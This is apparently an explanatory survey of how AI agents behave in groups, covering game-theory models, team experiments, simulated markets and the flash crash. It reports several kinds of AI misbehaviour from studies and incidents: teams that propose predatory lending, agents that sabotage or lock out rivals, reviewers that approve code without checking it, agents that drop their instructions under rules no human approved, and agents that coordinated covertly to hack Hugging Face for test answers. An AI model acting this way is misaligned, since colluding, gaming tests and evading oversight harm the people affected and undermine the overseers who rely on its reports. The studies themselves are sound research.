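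With a hundred agents and β = 1.6, the threshold for λ is 0.994. A λ this high does not require almost complete selflessness, because λ applies to an average in which each other agent counts for only a hundredth. At the threshold, an agent values a point for someone else at about 0.53 of a point for itself in a group of five, and 0.62 in a group of a hundred. This figure never exceeds 1/β, or 0.625, so agents in large groups need to be only slightly more considerate than those in small ones.

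Mumcu and Yilmaz tested five small language models, each in groups of five agents. As λ approached 0.85, overloads became much rarer and welfare rose. In a further test of one model with β = 3, overloads stopped at a λ of about 0.5. The models only proposed how much to request, and a formula scored the proposals, so the tests don't show that language models can judge their effects on others. The formula's private score also left out the agent's share of the congestion cost. The threshold in the tests therefore depended partly on how the researchers scaled the two scores, which makes the match with the theory less informative.

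### Agents that serve different principals

So far, one designer has set all the goals. Sourbut and colleagues study *delegation games*, in which each principal has its own agent and only the agents act. They use four measures, each with a maximum of 1.

| Measure | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | The agent has the same preferences as its principal |
| Individual capability | The agent makes the best response to what the others do |
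| Collective alignment | All the agents have the same preferences |
| Collective capability | The agents achieve as much total welfare as their individual capabilities allow |

For the two alignment measures, Sourbut and colleagues put payoffs on a standard scale, so multiplying an agent's payoffs by ten doesn't change its individual alignment. With the scale from their experiments, the prisoner's dilemma has a collective alignment of about 0.08 and the stag hunt about 0.35. Two agents with opposite preferences would have a collective alignment of 0. An agent's individual capability is 0.5 if its payoff is halfway between those of its worst and best responses. Collective capability is 0 if the agents do no better than their worst equilibrium. Perfectly capable prisoners who averaged 2 each, halfway between 1 and 3, would have a collective capability of 0.5.

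A high score on one measure can't make up for a low score on another. Loyal, capable prisoners still defect on each other if they lack collective capability. Agents can also cooperate perfectly in pursuit of goals their principals dislike. If two calendar agents both want as many meetings as possible, better teamwork will fill their principals' diaries faster. Small errors can also add up. For any level of individual capability short of perfect, Sourbut and colleagues can construct a game in which flawless agents would all get their favourite outcome, but agents at that level may end up with nearly the worst.

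They combine the measures in a limit on how far the principals' average welfare can fall short of the best possible:

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The first term comes from individual misalignment. IAᵢ is agent i's individual alignment, m̂ᵢ is the strength of its principal's preferences, and K depends on how the analyst measures differences. The second term covers the agents' own failures. w* is their highest possible average payoff, w₀ is the average payoff in their worst equilibrium, and w_ε is the worst result that their individual errors allow. CC is their collective capability, and r converts their payoffs into their principals'. The remainder R is zero if the agents have identical preferences or if the same conversion rate applies to every pair of principal and agent. Otherwise, the agents may give one principal more weight than the principals'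 welfare measure would.

For the loyal, capable prisoners, every term in the bound on a principal's loss is zero except (1 − CC)(3 − 1). With no collective capability (CC = 0), each principal can lose up to 2, and does lose 2 when both agents defect. A collective capability of 0.75 would limit the loss to 0.5.

In randomly generated games, principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures, although the limit became looser in larger games. Alignment was much easier to estimate from data than capability. An observer who has only seen agents act together can't tell how well they would do alone, or what better results they have missed.

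### Who would deploy a considerate agent?

Sourbut and colleagues leave out how principals respond to each other's choice of agent, which economists study as *strategic delegation*. These responses matter a great deal when agents give weight to others. Suppose five principals share the resource above, with a capacity of 20 and β = 1.6, and no agent can request more than 10. Each principal deploys either a selfish agent or a considerate one with λ = 0.9. Selfish agents request 10, and considerate ones share whatever capacity is left.

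| Selfish agents | Payoff to each selfish agent | Payoff to each considerate agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 6.8 | −3.2 | 14 |
| 4 | 3.6 | −6.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.4 | – | 2 |

The considerate agents protect the resource from one or two selfish ones, but they bear the loss themselves. Each principal gains at least 6 by deploying a selfish agent, whatever the others do. If all of them do so, each ends up with 0.4 instead of 4. Letting principals choose their agents' goals therefore recreates the prisoner's dilemma among the principals. The problem doesn't arise if one company owns all five agents, and a platform could solve it by requiring a minimum λ, if it can check that agents comply.

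In a stag hunt, a principal may have a selfish reason to deploy a considerate agent. If a hunter values its partner's payoff as much as its own, the probability it must assign to its partner hunting stag before it does the same falls from 2/3 to 1/3. A partner who knows this has more reason to hunt stag too, and gains nothing by letting the considerate agent hunt stag alone.

In the prisoner's dilemma, considerate agents are easy to exploit. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator loses 2 points and gives its partner 3, so it must value its partner's points at least 2/3 as much as its own. An agent that cooperates with a defector loses only 1 point and gives the defector 4, so a weight of 1/4 is enough. Any agent considerate enough to cooperate with a cooperator will therefore also cooperate with a defector, and its principal will get 0. Such an agent also looks disloyal, because a weight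 of 2/3 gives it an individual alignment of only about 0.64, even though two such agents would get their principals 3 points each instead of the 1 they would get if both defected.

A safer design would give weight only to agents that pass a test showing that they do the same, and defect against the rest. If the test is perfect, such a conditional cooperator gets 3 with another conditional cooperator and 1 with a selfish agent, so it never does worse than a selfish agent would against either. If a selfish agent passes with probability q, it gets 1 + 4q on average against conditional cooperators, who get 3 with each other. Faking is the better strategy once q exceeds 1/2, so the test must catch at least half the fakes, and considerably more if conditional cooperators are to avoid frequent losses.

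Such agents could still harm people outside the group. If two sellers' agents value each other's profits at 2/3 of their own, they will keep their prices high at the buyers' expense. To prevent this, the agents' goals would have to include the buyers' welfare, which neither seller has any reason to add.

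## Do well-behaved AI agents make a well-behaved group?

Developers mostly test AI models one at a time. If good behavior carried over from members to groups, those tests would also show that teams of such models are safe. In 2026, several research groups tested whether it does by putting agents in teams, shared computer systems and markets, and measuring the joint result.

### One agent against a team of copies

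Shen and colleagues found that teams of AI agents met business goals better than a single agent did, but met ethical standards less well. They gave 12 tasks to a single copy of Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from August 2025, and to teams of copies of the same model. In ten of the tasks, the agents worked as a business consultancy. Each task was modelled on a case in which a US agency had acted against a company. Team members had jobs such as cost analyst or web searcher and emailed each other, and one wrote the final proposal. The single agent got the same list of jobs and had to imagine the team's discussion before writing its proposal.

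In one task, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25%. It earns the most from lower-income and minority customers who keep refinancing their loans. The single agent refused to target these customers and suggested programmes to improve their finances. A team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes, offering them loans with automatic refinancing, and keeping records that would satisfy regulators. On scales from 0 to 1, Shen and colleagues gave the single agent 0.1 for business value and 1.0 for ethics, and gave the team 0.8 for business value and 0.35 for ethics.

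A panel of language models scored the ethics of each proposal from 1 to 7, using principles from the constitution that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on average. They also refused more often, and refusals got the top score, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, saw a similar gap in a sample of 74 proposals, giving single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, only one person rated each proposal.

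The researchers scored the other two tasks without judges, by running the agents' software and counting the results. One program had to recommend 50 news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending one home. The teams' programs got more views than those written by single agents but recommended more misinformation. They also spent less per patient but missed more cases of sepsis.

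### How the teams went wrong

In one run of the news task, 88% of the articles that a team's program recommended were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent's. One team member had written documentation that promised to limit misinformation. Another had written the code that ranked the articles, which gave each one a score of

0.7 × (estimated misinformation) + 0.3 × (confidence in the estimate)

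and put the highest scores first. At a confidence of 0.8, an article rated 0.9 for misinformation scored 0.87, and one rated 0.1 scored only 0.31. That would be a sensible order for a list of articles to send to fact-checkers. As a list of recommendations, it did the opposite of what the documentation promised, and neither agent had seen enough of the other's work to notice.

Dividing up the work caused similar trouble in the consultancy. An agent that only had to project revenues or search the web usually did so without considering how the whole proposal would affect people. Some agents saw the problem and objected, but other agents ignored their emails or stopped writing to them. Agents also tended to be helpful to one another. When one suggested something unethical, others often added a warning instead of rejecting the idea.

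A team that reassigns work when a member refuses it can end up about as scrupulous as its least scrupulous member. Suppose each of ten agents refuses a harmful request 80% of the time, and refused requests go to any other agent willing to accept them. If the agents decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, compared with 20% for an agent working alone. Copies of one model will often decide alike, which lowers the chance, but never below 20%.

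Shen and colleagues report that simple forms of review between agents did not close the gap. In the software teams, a second agent had to approve each piece of code, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve it without comparing it with their own work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* similarly reports that AIs reviewing other AIs' work are much more likely to miss cheating unless they are told to look for it and what kind to expect.

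Shen and colleagues tested 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and others with none, and found that the structure made little difference. The number of agents instructed to ignore ethics did matter. Adding even a few of them to a well-behaved team lowered its ethics score without a matching gain in business value.

### The gap depends on the model

Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.5, released three months after Opus 4.1. Anthropic had tested the newer model specifically for safety as an agent, and the researchers suspect that it also had more alignment training. The table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

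| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | No significant change |

The gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings, although a few Opus 4.5 consultancies still wrote very unethical proposals. In the news task, the newer model did about 0.21 better both alone and in teams, so the gap between single agents and teams remained.

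OpenAI's models showed no such gap, but this is not reassuring. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format, so its teams did worse at business too. All of these models are now old, and the tasks deliberately made profit conflict with ethics. The experiments show that a team can behave much worse than its members do alone, but not how often this happens with current models in ordinary work.

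### When every agent has the same idea

Anthropic ran a wider range of experiments in August 2026, including the one in which AI sellers matched each other's prices to the penny without a private channel. Copies of a model often made the same choice even when they had countless options. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents that could talk to each other were each told to build something impressive. More than half chose one of two kinds of program, and they ran into similar failures. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's payoff.

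This similarity changes the risk for the group even if each agent is as reliable as before. Suppose each of a hundred agents makes a certain mistake 1% of the time. On average, one of them makes it. If they err independently, ten or more will almost never make it together. If they are copies facing the same situation, all hundred may make it together 1% of the time. Testing a single agent would show a 1% error rate in both cases.

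Anthropic also had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they soon set up programs that requested a place as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Like Hardin's herders, locally rational agents will overuse a queue that puts no limit or price on requests. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum where agents could agree on rules might help, but only if the agents are inclined to cooperate.

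Agents sometimes share a queue more considerately when they can see who is waiting. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) gave an agent just enough computing capacity to finish its jobs before a deadline. A second agent then arrived and could not run anything unless the first gave up some of its places in the queue. Of the five models tested, xAI's Grok 4.3 was the most willing to give up places. Such consideration may be a problem for safety, because developers often use one model to check another, and an agent inclined to help its peers may check them poorly. In other settings, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored their own model family over others.

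### Facts that only one member knows

Agents can also fail as a group even when they all want the right answer. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of Anna, and each also knows one point in favour of Ben that the others don't. Each agent therefore starts out preferring Anna. But together they know four points for Ben and only three for Anna, so Ben is the better choice if all the points count equally.

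Anthropic tested groups of four agents on problems of this kind, 400 times for each model. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, voted for the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. Human groups make the same mistake because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

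Telling agents to trust a lone dissenter would help here but would do harm when the dissenter is lying. In another experiment, an agent chose between options using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could find the liar by comparing overlapping reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models, which are smaller, fell to 62%. Agents therefore need to judge whom to trust in each case, because making them more trusting or more suspicious in general would fix one problem and worsen the other.

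### Three agents with contradictory orders

In one experiment, Anthropic researchers told each of three copies of a model to translate the same program into a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work while protecting their own. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model, and each run lasted four hours.

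With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. The Mythos agents often locked out their rivals before making peace, so greater ability did not simply make the agents more peaceful.

No outcome could have satisfied all three orders, so the conflict began with the people who gave them. That makes it hard to say what a perfectly aligned agent would have done. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language made the program fastest, and the losers gave up. That ended the fighting, but the losers had abandoned their instructions under a rule that no human had approved. The agent working in Rust had also looked for a test that seemed neutral but that Rust would probably win. In many other truces, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a human to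 decide. That seems better, since only the people who gave the orders could say which order mattered most.

### A town where money stops moving

A group can also produce poor results without any member doing anything wrong. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 language model agents in a simulation of a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts, bought food and owned some of the businesses, and business owners could change prices and wages. The researchers compared two-week runs with few tourists to runs with 12 times as many arrivals.

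| | Few tourists | Many tourists |
|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 |
| Wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 |
| Wages as a share of revenue | 90% | 20% |
| Menu items whose price changed | 0.27% | 0.32% |

Revenue rose 4.6-fold, but almost none of the increase reached the workers. Hayek's account of markets relies on people changing their prices when conditions change, and these owners hardly ever did. In a separate test, 20 agents each received 5,000 rupees. After 13 simulated days, they still held about 97% of it, whereas people typically spend between a fifth and a half of a windfall.

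The design of the simulation explains part of this. Menu prices stayed fixed unless an owner chose to change them, and nobody reminded owners that they could. The length of the test also mattered. After two weeks, the ranking of agents by wealth had barely changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between the first day and the last. The correlation was 0.83 in four runs of 12 weeks and 0.75 in a single run of 26 weeks. Replacing the language model changed every outcome the researchers measured and lowered median wealth by 23%. Removing the agents' memories had no detectable effect on the economy, although a small effect could easily go undetected in six pairs of runs.

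### When knowing more means trading less

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents trade better when they know more about each other. They told ten models to maximise their own gains. In one condition, agents knew only how the others ranked the goods, or how buyers ranked by value and sellers by cost. In the other, they knew the exact values.

| Setting | Model | Share of possible gains, rankings only | Share of possible gains, exact values |
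|---|---|---|---|
| Trade between two agents | GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| Trade between two agents | GPT-6 Luna | 69% | 79% |
| Trade between two agents | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| Auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

Knowing the other agent's exact values helped some models find better trades, but it also let agents work out how much they could demand. Suppose agent A values each unit of good X at 1 and each unit of good Y at 3, while agent B values X at 3 and Y at 1. If A swaps two units of X for two of Y, each agent gains 4. If A gives only one unit of X for the two units of Y, A gains 5 and B gains 1, so the total gain falls from 8 to 6. A can't be sure that B would accept this second trade unless it knows B's exact values, rather than only which good B prefers. With GPT-6 Sol, in markets that gave the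 second agent more room for such demands, exact values raised that agent's gain by 11 percentage points and lowered the other agent's by 22.5 points.

The auction losses came from trades that never happened. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price simultaneously, and a paired buyer and seller traded only if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Suppose an item costs a seller 40 and is worth 100 to a buyer, and both know this. Any price from 40 to 100 is an equilibrium if both name it, but the seller wants a high price and the buyer a low one. If the seller asks 80 and the buyer offers 60, they don't trade, and they lose a joint gain of 60. So even with full information, they face a version of the restaurant game, in which each goes to the place it prefers. When the agents had exact values, sellers raised their markups over cost with every model, and buyers lowered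 their offers with nearly every model.

More information can also help. When two agents had ten goods to trade instead of two, nine of the ten models gained more with exact values, because good exchanges were harder to find. Full information led to nearly the best possible result when a mediator knew all the values and proposed the exchange with the highest total gain. The markets were chosen to bring out these effects, so losses in real trade may differ in size.

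Other experiments suggest that the rules of a market matter as much as the agents in it. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) kept the agents and payoffs of a small market the same and changed only the rules of exchange. This altered the results about as much as large differences between model families did. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that double auctions among language models converged on the competitive equilibrium less well than those among people.

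### Teams that worked

The best evidence that large teams of agents can work well comes from mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A team of Claude agents rewrote the mathematics, which follows Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, the work took 11 days, 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code.

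Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* recounts that an early attempt with several agents stalled because they lost track of the project's state. The team succeeded after it began using Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab members helped build. Prove2Me keeps a shared map of the statements that need proof and shows which depend on which. An agent can take any open statement, and its proof counts only if Lean accepts it.

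This arrangement removes most of the ways in which the other teams failed. If one agent proves that A follows from B and C, and others prove B and C, then A is true, no matter who wrote each part or whether they talked to each other. An agent also gains nothing by exaggerating its success. The check is essential at this scale. If each of 29,500 steps were right 99.9% of the time and nobody checked them, the chance of an error-free proof would be less than one in a trillion.

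Agents can manage with less central direction if they have such a check. The company Axiom Math had its agents translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,650 pages on algebra and geometry, into some 16 million lines of Lean. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company imposed only a loose hierarchy and that agents found many of their own tasks.

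Teams can also do well without formal proof when the parts of a job are fairly independent. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents used a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent judged the results. They found 266 flaws, while agents working alone on assigned sections found 21 with about a quarter as much computation. In the sections that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. The team did better mainly because it could choose where to look and let members specialise. Building a computer game was harder because the agents' code had to fit together, and the games were bad in every case. With 80 agents, two older models proposed about 900 changes each but completed few of them. Agents running two newer models avoided conflicts by rarely touching each other's files, and only Sonnet 5 agents shared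 code and still completed most of their changes.

### Does alignment carry over from agents to groups?

Großmann argues that aligned agents do not necessarily make an aligned group, so developers have to establish alignment again for each group. The usual reply, which he partly concedes, is that the agents in the groups studied so far were imperfectly aligned to begin with. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, who shares much of Großmann's view, applies this reply to a case outside the laboratory, where agents that joined in each other's misconduct had probably already been looking for ways to cheat. Several of the experiments also fit the reply, since an agent that sabotages a colleague's work has a flaw of its own, whatever the colleague did, and so does a reviewer that approves code without checking it properly. Opus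 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings, which also supports the reply if better training of the individual model was the cause.

But this reply doesn't cover every case. When GPT-6 Sol's agents demanded more and reduced the total gain, they were following instructions, and the agent that made the demand usually served its own side better. Making each agent more loyal would not have recovered the loss. An agent in a team may also lack the facts it needs to behave well. One consultant can list the postcodes where customers are most profitable, and another can design a loan that refinances automatically. Each piece could have a harmless use, but together they become a plan to keep poor families in debt. An agent that saw only one piece could refuse every request it recognised as harmful and still contribute to that plan.

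Großmann is therefore right that tests of single agents can't certify a group, but "does not compose" is too sweeping. Correctness composes in a formal proof, because a computer can check each part separately and valid steps remain valid when agents combine them. Fair lending is different because it depends on how the list of customers and the loan terms fit together. Developers can sometimes turn a goal for the group into a rule for its parts, such as by requiring the same loan terms in every postcode. Where they can't, someone with the authority to reject the finished plan has to examine it as a whole.

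## What happens where AI agents meet in real markets and institutions?

A company that runs a whole team of agents can inspect and reject the team's plan, but agents that meet in a financial market or on the open internet belong to many owners and may have no joint plan to inspect. Few such encounters have gone badly wrong in public so far, so most warnings from central banks and governments rest on simulations and forecasts.

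### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. In a joint inquiry published almost five months later, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the fall to a fund manager who used an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

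High-frequency traders, whose programs hold each position very briefly, bought some of these contracts and then began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program sold faster as volume rose. Under its rule, if 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, its target for the next minute is about 900. If traders pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 50,000, the target rises to 4,500, even if nobody wants to hold more of them.

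The futures exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, and futures prices began to recover. But many automated traders in individual shares had withdrawn, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% higher or lower than moments earlier. The inquiry may not have found every cause. In 2016 a British trader pleaded guilty to placing large orders he meant to cancel, and prosecutors said the orders had contributed to the crash.

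*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) models how market makers, who normally stand ready to buy and sell, withdraw from a market. In the model, they leave once conditions pass a threshold, and then stay out even across a range of conditions that would not have made them leave.

### AI speculators in a simulated market

The programs of 2010 mostly followed rules that people had written. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) describes simulations, run with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, in which programs discover their own strategies. In the first set, Q-learning programs played speculators with private information about an asset. Speculators who trade heavily on such information quickly push the price to its true value, which leaves little profit for any of them, whereas a cartel would trade less and earn more.

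The trading programs earned cartel-like profits when other traders did very little or a lot of random trading, but not at levels in between. When there was little random trading, the programs learned to avoid trading heavily, because that would push the price past a threshold and lead the others to trade heavily too, lowering everyone's profits. When there was a lot, they gave up on aggressive strategies after some bad luck. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both make trading more expensive and prices less informative. Pricing programs that keep prices high could also be doing so either because they have learned that price cuts bring retaliation or because they have failed to learn.

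The second set used programs that could also plan ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) presented it to a wider audience. The market included trend-followers, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. Suppose good news raises an asset's value from 100 to 110. If the speculators keep buying until the price reaches 115, trend-followers join in and push it to 125. The speculators then sell to them as the price falls back to 110. A speculator who bought at 108 on average and sold at 118 would make 10 per share at the trend-followers' expense.

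Economists already knew that rational speculators could profit by exaggerating a trend. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons why it is harder for speculators to do this together. Once the bubble is large, each speculator gains by selling before the others. And if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator who didn't cooperate. The simulated speculators overcame both problems without communicating, by using a more complex version of the price thresholds.

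The result requires a few well-informed speculators, strong trend-following, and limits on the traders who would otherwise correct the price. Goldstein argues that such experiments generalise more easily than experiments on people, because a program can't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. That is true of a simple Q-learning program, though the simulated market may still leave out something important. It is less clear for newer models, because Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, mentions evidence in *Agents of change* (2026) that some behave differently when tested. Goldstein (2026) also presented early theoretical work in which human traders may keep an advantage over AI in many cases.

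### When many funds use similar models

Agents can destabilise a market without trying to, just by making the same decisions. Suppose a hundred funds each buy or sell $1 million worth of a share, with equal probability. If they decide independently, most of the orders cancel out, and the typical imbalance is about $10 million. If the correlation between any two funds' decisions is only 0.1, the typical imbalance is about $33 million, and at 0.5 it is about $71 million.

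*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a model in which systemic risk grows faster than AI's share of trading. It also predicts that AI-driven funds will make similar errors in calm markets as well as in crises. If so, regulators could look for similar errors before a crisis.

Some evidence suggests that funds are becoming more alike. According to The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*, Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen studied nearly a million holdings of institutional funds and found that portfolios grew more similar as AI spread, especially at firms that used it more. This doesn't prove that AI caused the change, since those firms may have differed in other ways. Similar models may also share weaknesses. In another study, researchers built ten trading models and fooled all of them with tiny changes to news headlines. Altering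 one story about one share on one day cut a model's total return by about 18 percentage points. If many funds relied on such models, one altered headline could make them all trade in the same direction.

Traders with similar rules already amplify price movements without AI. For example, a fund that promises investors twice the daily return on shares might take $100 million of their money and borrow enough to hold $200 million of shares. If prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth $180 million and the investors' stake is $80 million. To hold twice that stake, or $160 million, the fund must sell $20 million of shares into a falling market. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites recent share-price swings in South Korea as evidence that such funds can make falls worse. It adds that hedge funds reducing their borrowing amplified the fall in AI-related shares after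 the US midterm elections.

The Bank of England has grown more concerned about AI trading over the past year, but its concern is still mostly about the future. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

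Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's view that many agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each works as intended. The committee also judged that such agents are still little used in the most important financial functions. In a survey of financial firms published in October, 80% of those that answered in full used agents to support decisions under human control, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

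Breeden says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank is working with other institutions to simulate markets and find out which features of agents lead to herding. Breeden also raises the possibility of building public goals into agents' objectives, or creating a "kill switch" that would limit or stop trading across a whole market.

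### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that during a test, its models had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data (LBC, *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*). The agents were supposed to work independently on cybersecurity problems. According to Anderson, citing a talk by OpenAI researchers, they instead found unintended ways to communicate and coordinated the attack to get the answers to their test. At least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same.

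Colleagues' behavior is often useful evidence of what is allowed. It is much weaker evidence when they are copies of the same model, because they are likely to misjudge the same things.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a group's behavior can depend strongly on small differences in its members' willingness to follow others. Suppose that in a group of a hundred agents, one cheats whatever the others do, a second cheats once it sees one other agent cheating, a third once it sees two, and so on. All hundred end up cheating. If the second agent instead waits until it sees two others cheating, only the first cheats. A developer who tested each agent separately would find one agent that cheats in either group.

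The incident shows that an agent can treat its peers' misconduct as a reason to continue, but it doesn't show how much difference this made. Anderson notes that agents would probably have found the shared channel only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers may therefore have given them an excuse for something they would have done anyway. This could also explain why there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack.

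The conditions were also unusual because OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely than usual to refuse cybersecurity tasks. How much alignment training the models had received isn't yet public. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to others. Outside investigations were still under way in late August.

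By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web (October 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters (December 2026). Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research.

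### Institutions built for people

Companies, courts and regulators mostly deal with people and organisations that people run. Their procedures tend to assume that events happen at human speed, that each party has a separate identity, and that a bad reputation will follow whoever earned it. AI agents can undermine all three assumptions.

The flash crash was over long before any official could have understood it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can change an AI system in days, while laws, skills and social norms may take months or years to adjust. Having a person approve every action is rarely a solution. If an agent made 10,000 trades a day and each took ten seconds to approve, approving one day's trades would take almost 28 hours. Breeden also considers human approval of every action unrealistic,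 and notes that existing financial rules were not written for autonomous agents.

Business Quarter reports that when something goes wrong, financial firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. When regulators suspect collusion, they look for messages or other evidence of intent, because people find it hard to collude without communicating. Goldstein argues that this approach may miss programs that learn to do so.

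In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), the economist Markus Brunnermeier describes financial institutions as ways for people to rely on expert knowledge they lack. A saver can trust a bank's accounts without understanding them because an auditor has checked them. Brunnermeier fears that AI agents will learn to predict people while people remain unable to understand or predict the agents. He recommends keeping some markets separate so that people can still run them if necessary, and simplifying central banks' rules. A human fallback would be useful even if agents prove easier to understand than he fears, because people may also need to step in when a system fails.

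### The case for aligning institutions

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even an agent that follows its specification perfectly can make things worse once others adapt to it. They imagine AI booking agents that reserve tables their users won't need. Suppose each diner's agent books three restaurants and the diner goes to one. A restaurant that takes 50 bookings for its 50 tables would fill only about 17. If it takes 150 bookings, it will fill most of its tables, but on roughly half of all nights it will have to turn away someone with a reservation. That risk gives diners who used to book one table a reason to book several.

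The agent that first made extra bookings had learned when restaurants honoured reservations, and its success helped to end that practice. Trivedi and colleagues call such behaviour *self-undermining*. They trace it to the usual practice of training and testing AI on data that do not respond to the system. They recommend testing AI among other agents that adapt, and designing institutions along with the agents, so that society can steer towards better equilibria. These institutions must also be legitimate, because people will resist or avoid arrangements they consider unfair.

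Joe Edelman and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2025 under the name *full-stack alignment*. They argued that developers can't ensure good results for society just by making each AI system serve its operator, since the operator may be a company or government with harmful incentives. They therefore proposed that both the systems and the institutions around them should serve what people value.

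Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a more gradual danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions can neglect people with fewer consequences. For example, a government that gets most of its money from taxes on wages has to keep its workers productive, while one that gets it from a few AI companies has less reason to. People could lose influence this way without any AI disobeying an order. This is a forecast based on an argument about incentives, and nobody has observed the whole process.

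Loyal AI agents might prevent such a decline by warning people about it and helping them organise. That would work where people lack information or find it too difficult to negotiate. But if each person or company gains by adopting a system that weakens everyone's position, a loyal agent may recommend adopting it, just as a loyal agent defects in the prisoner's dilemma. In that case, people would still need binding agreements or laws.

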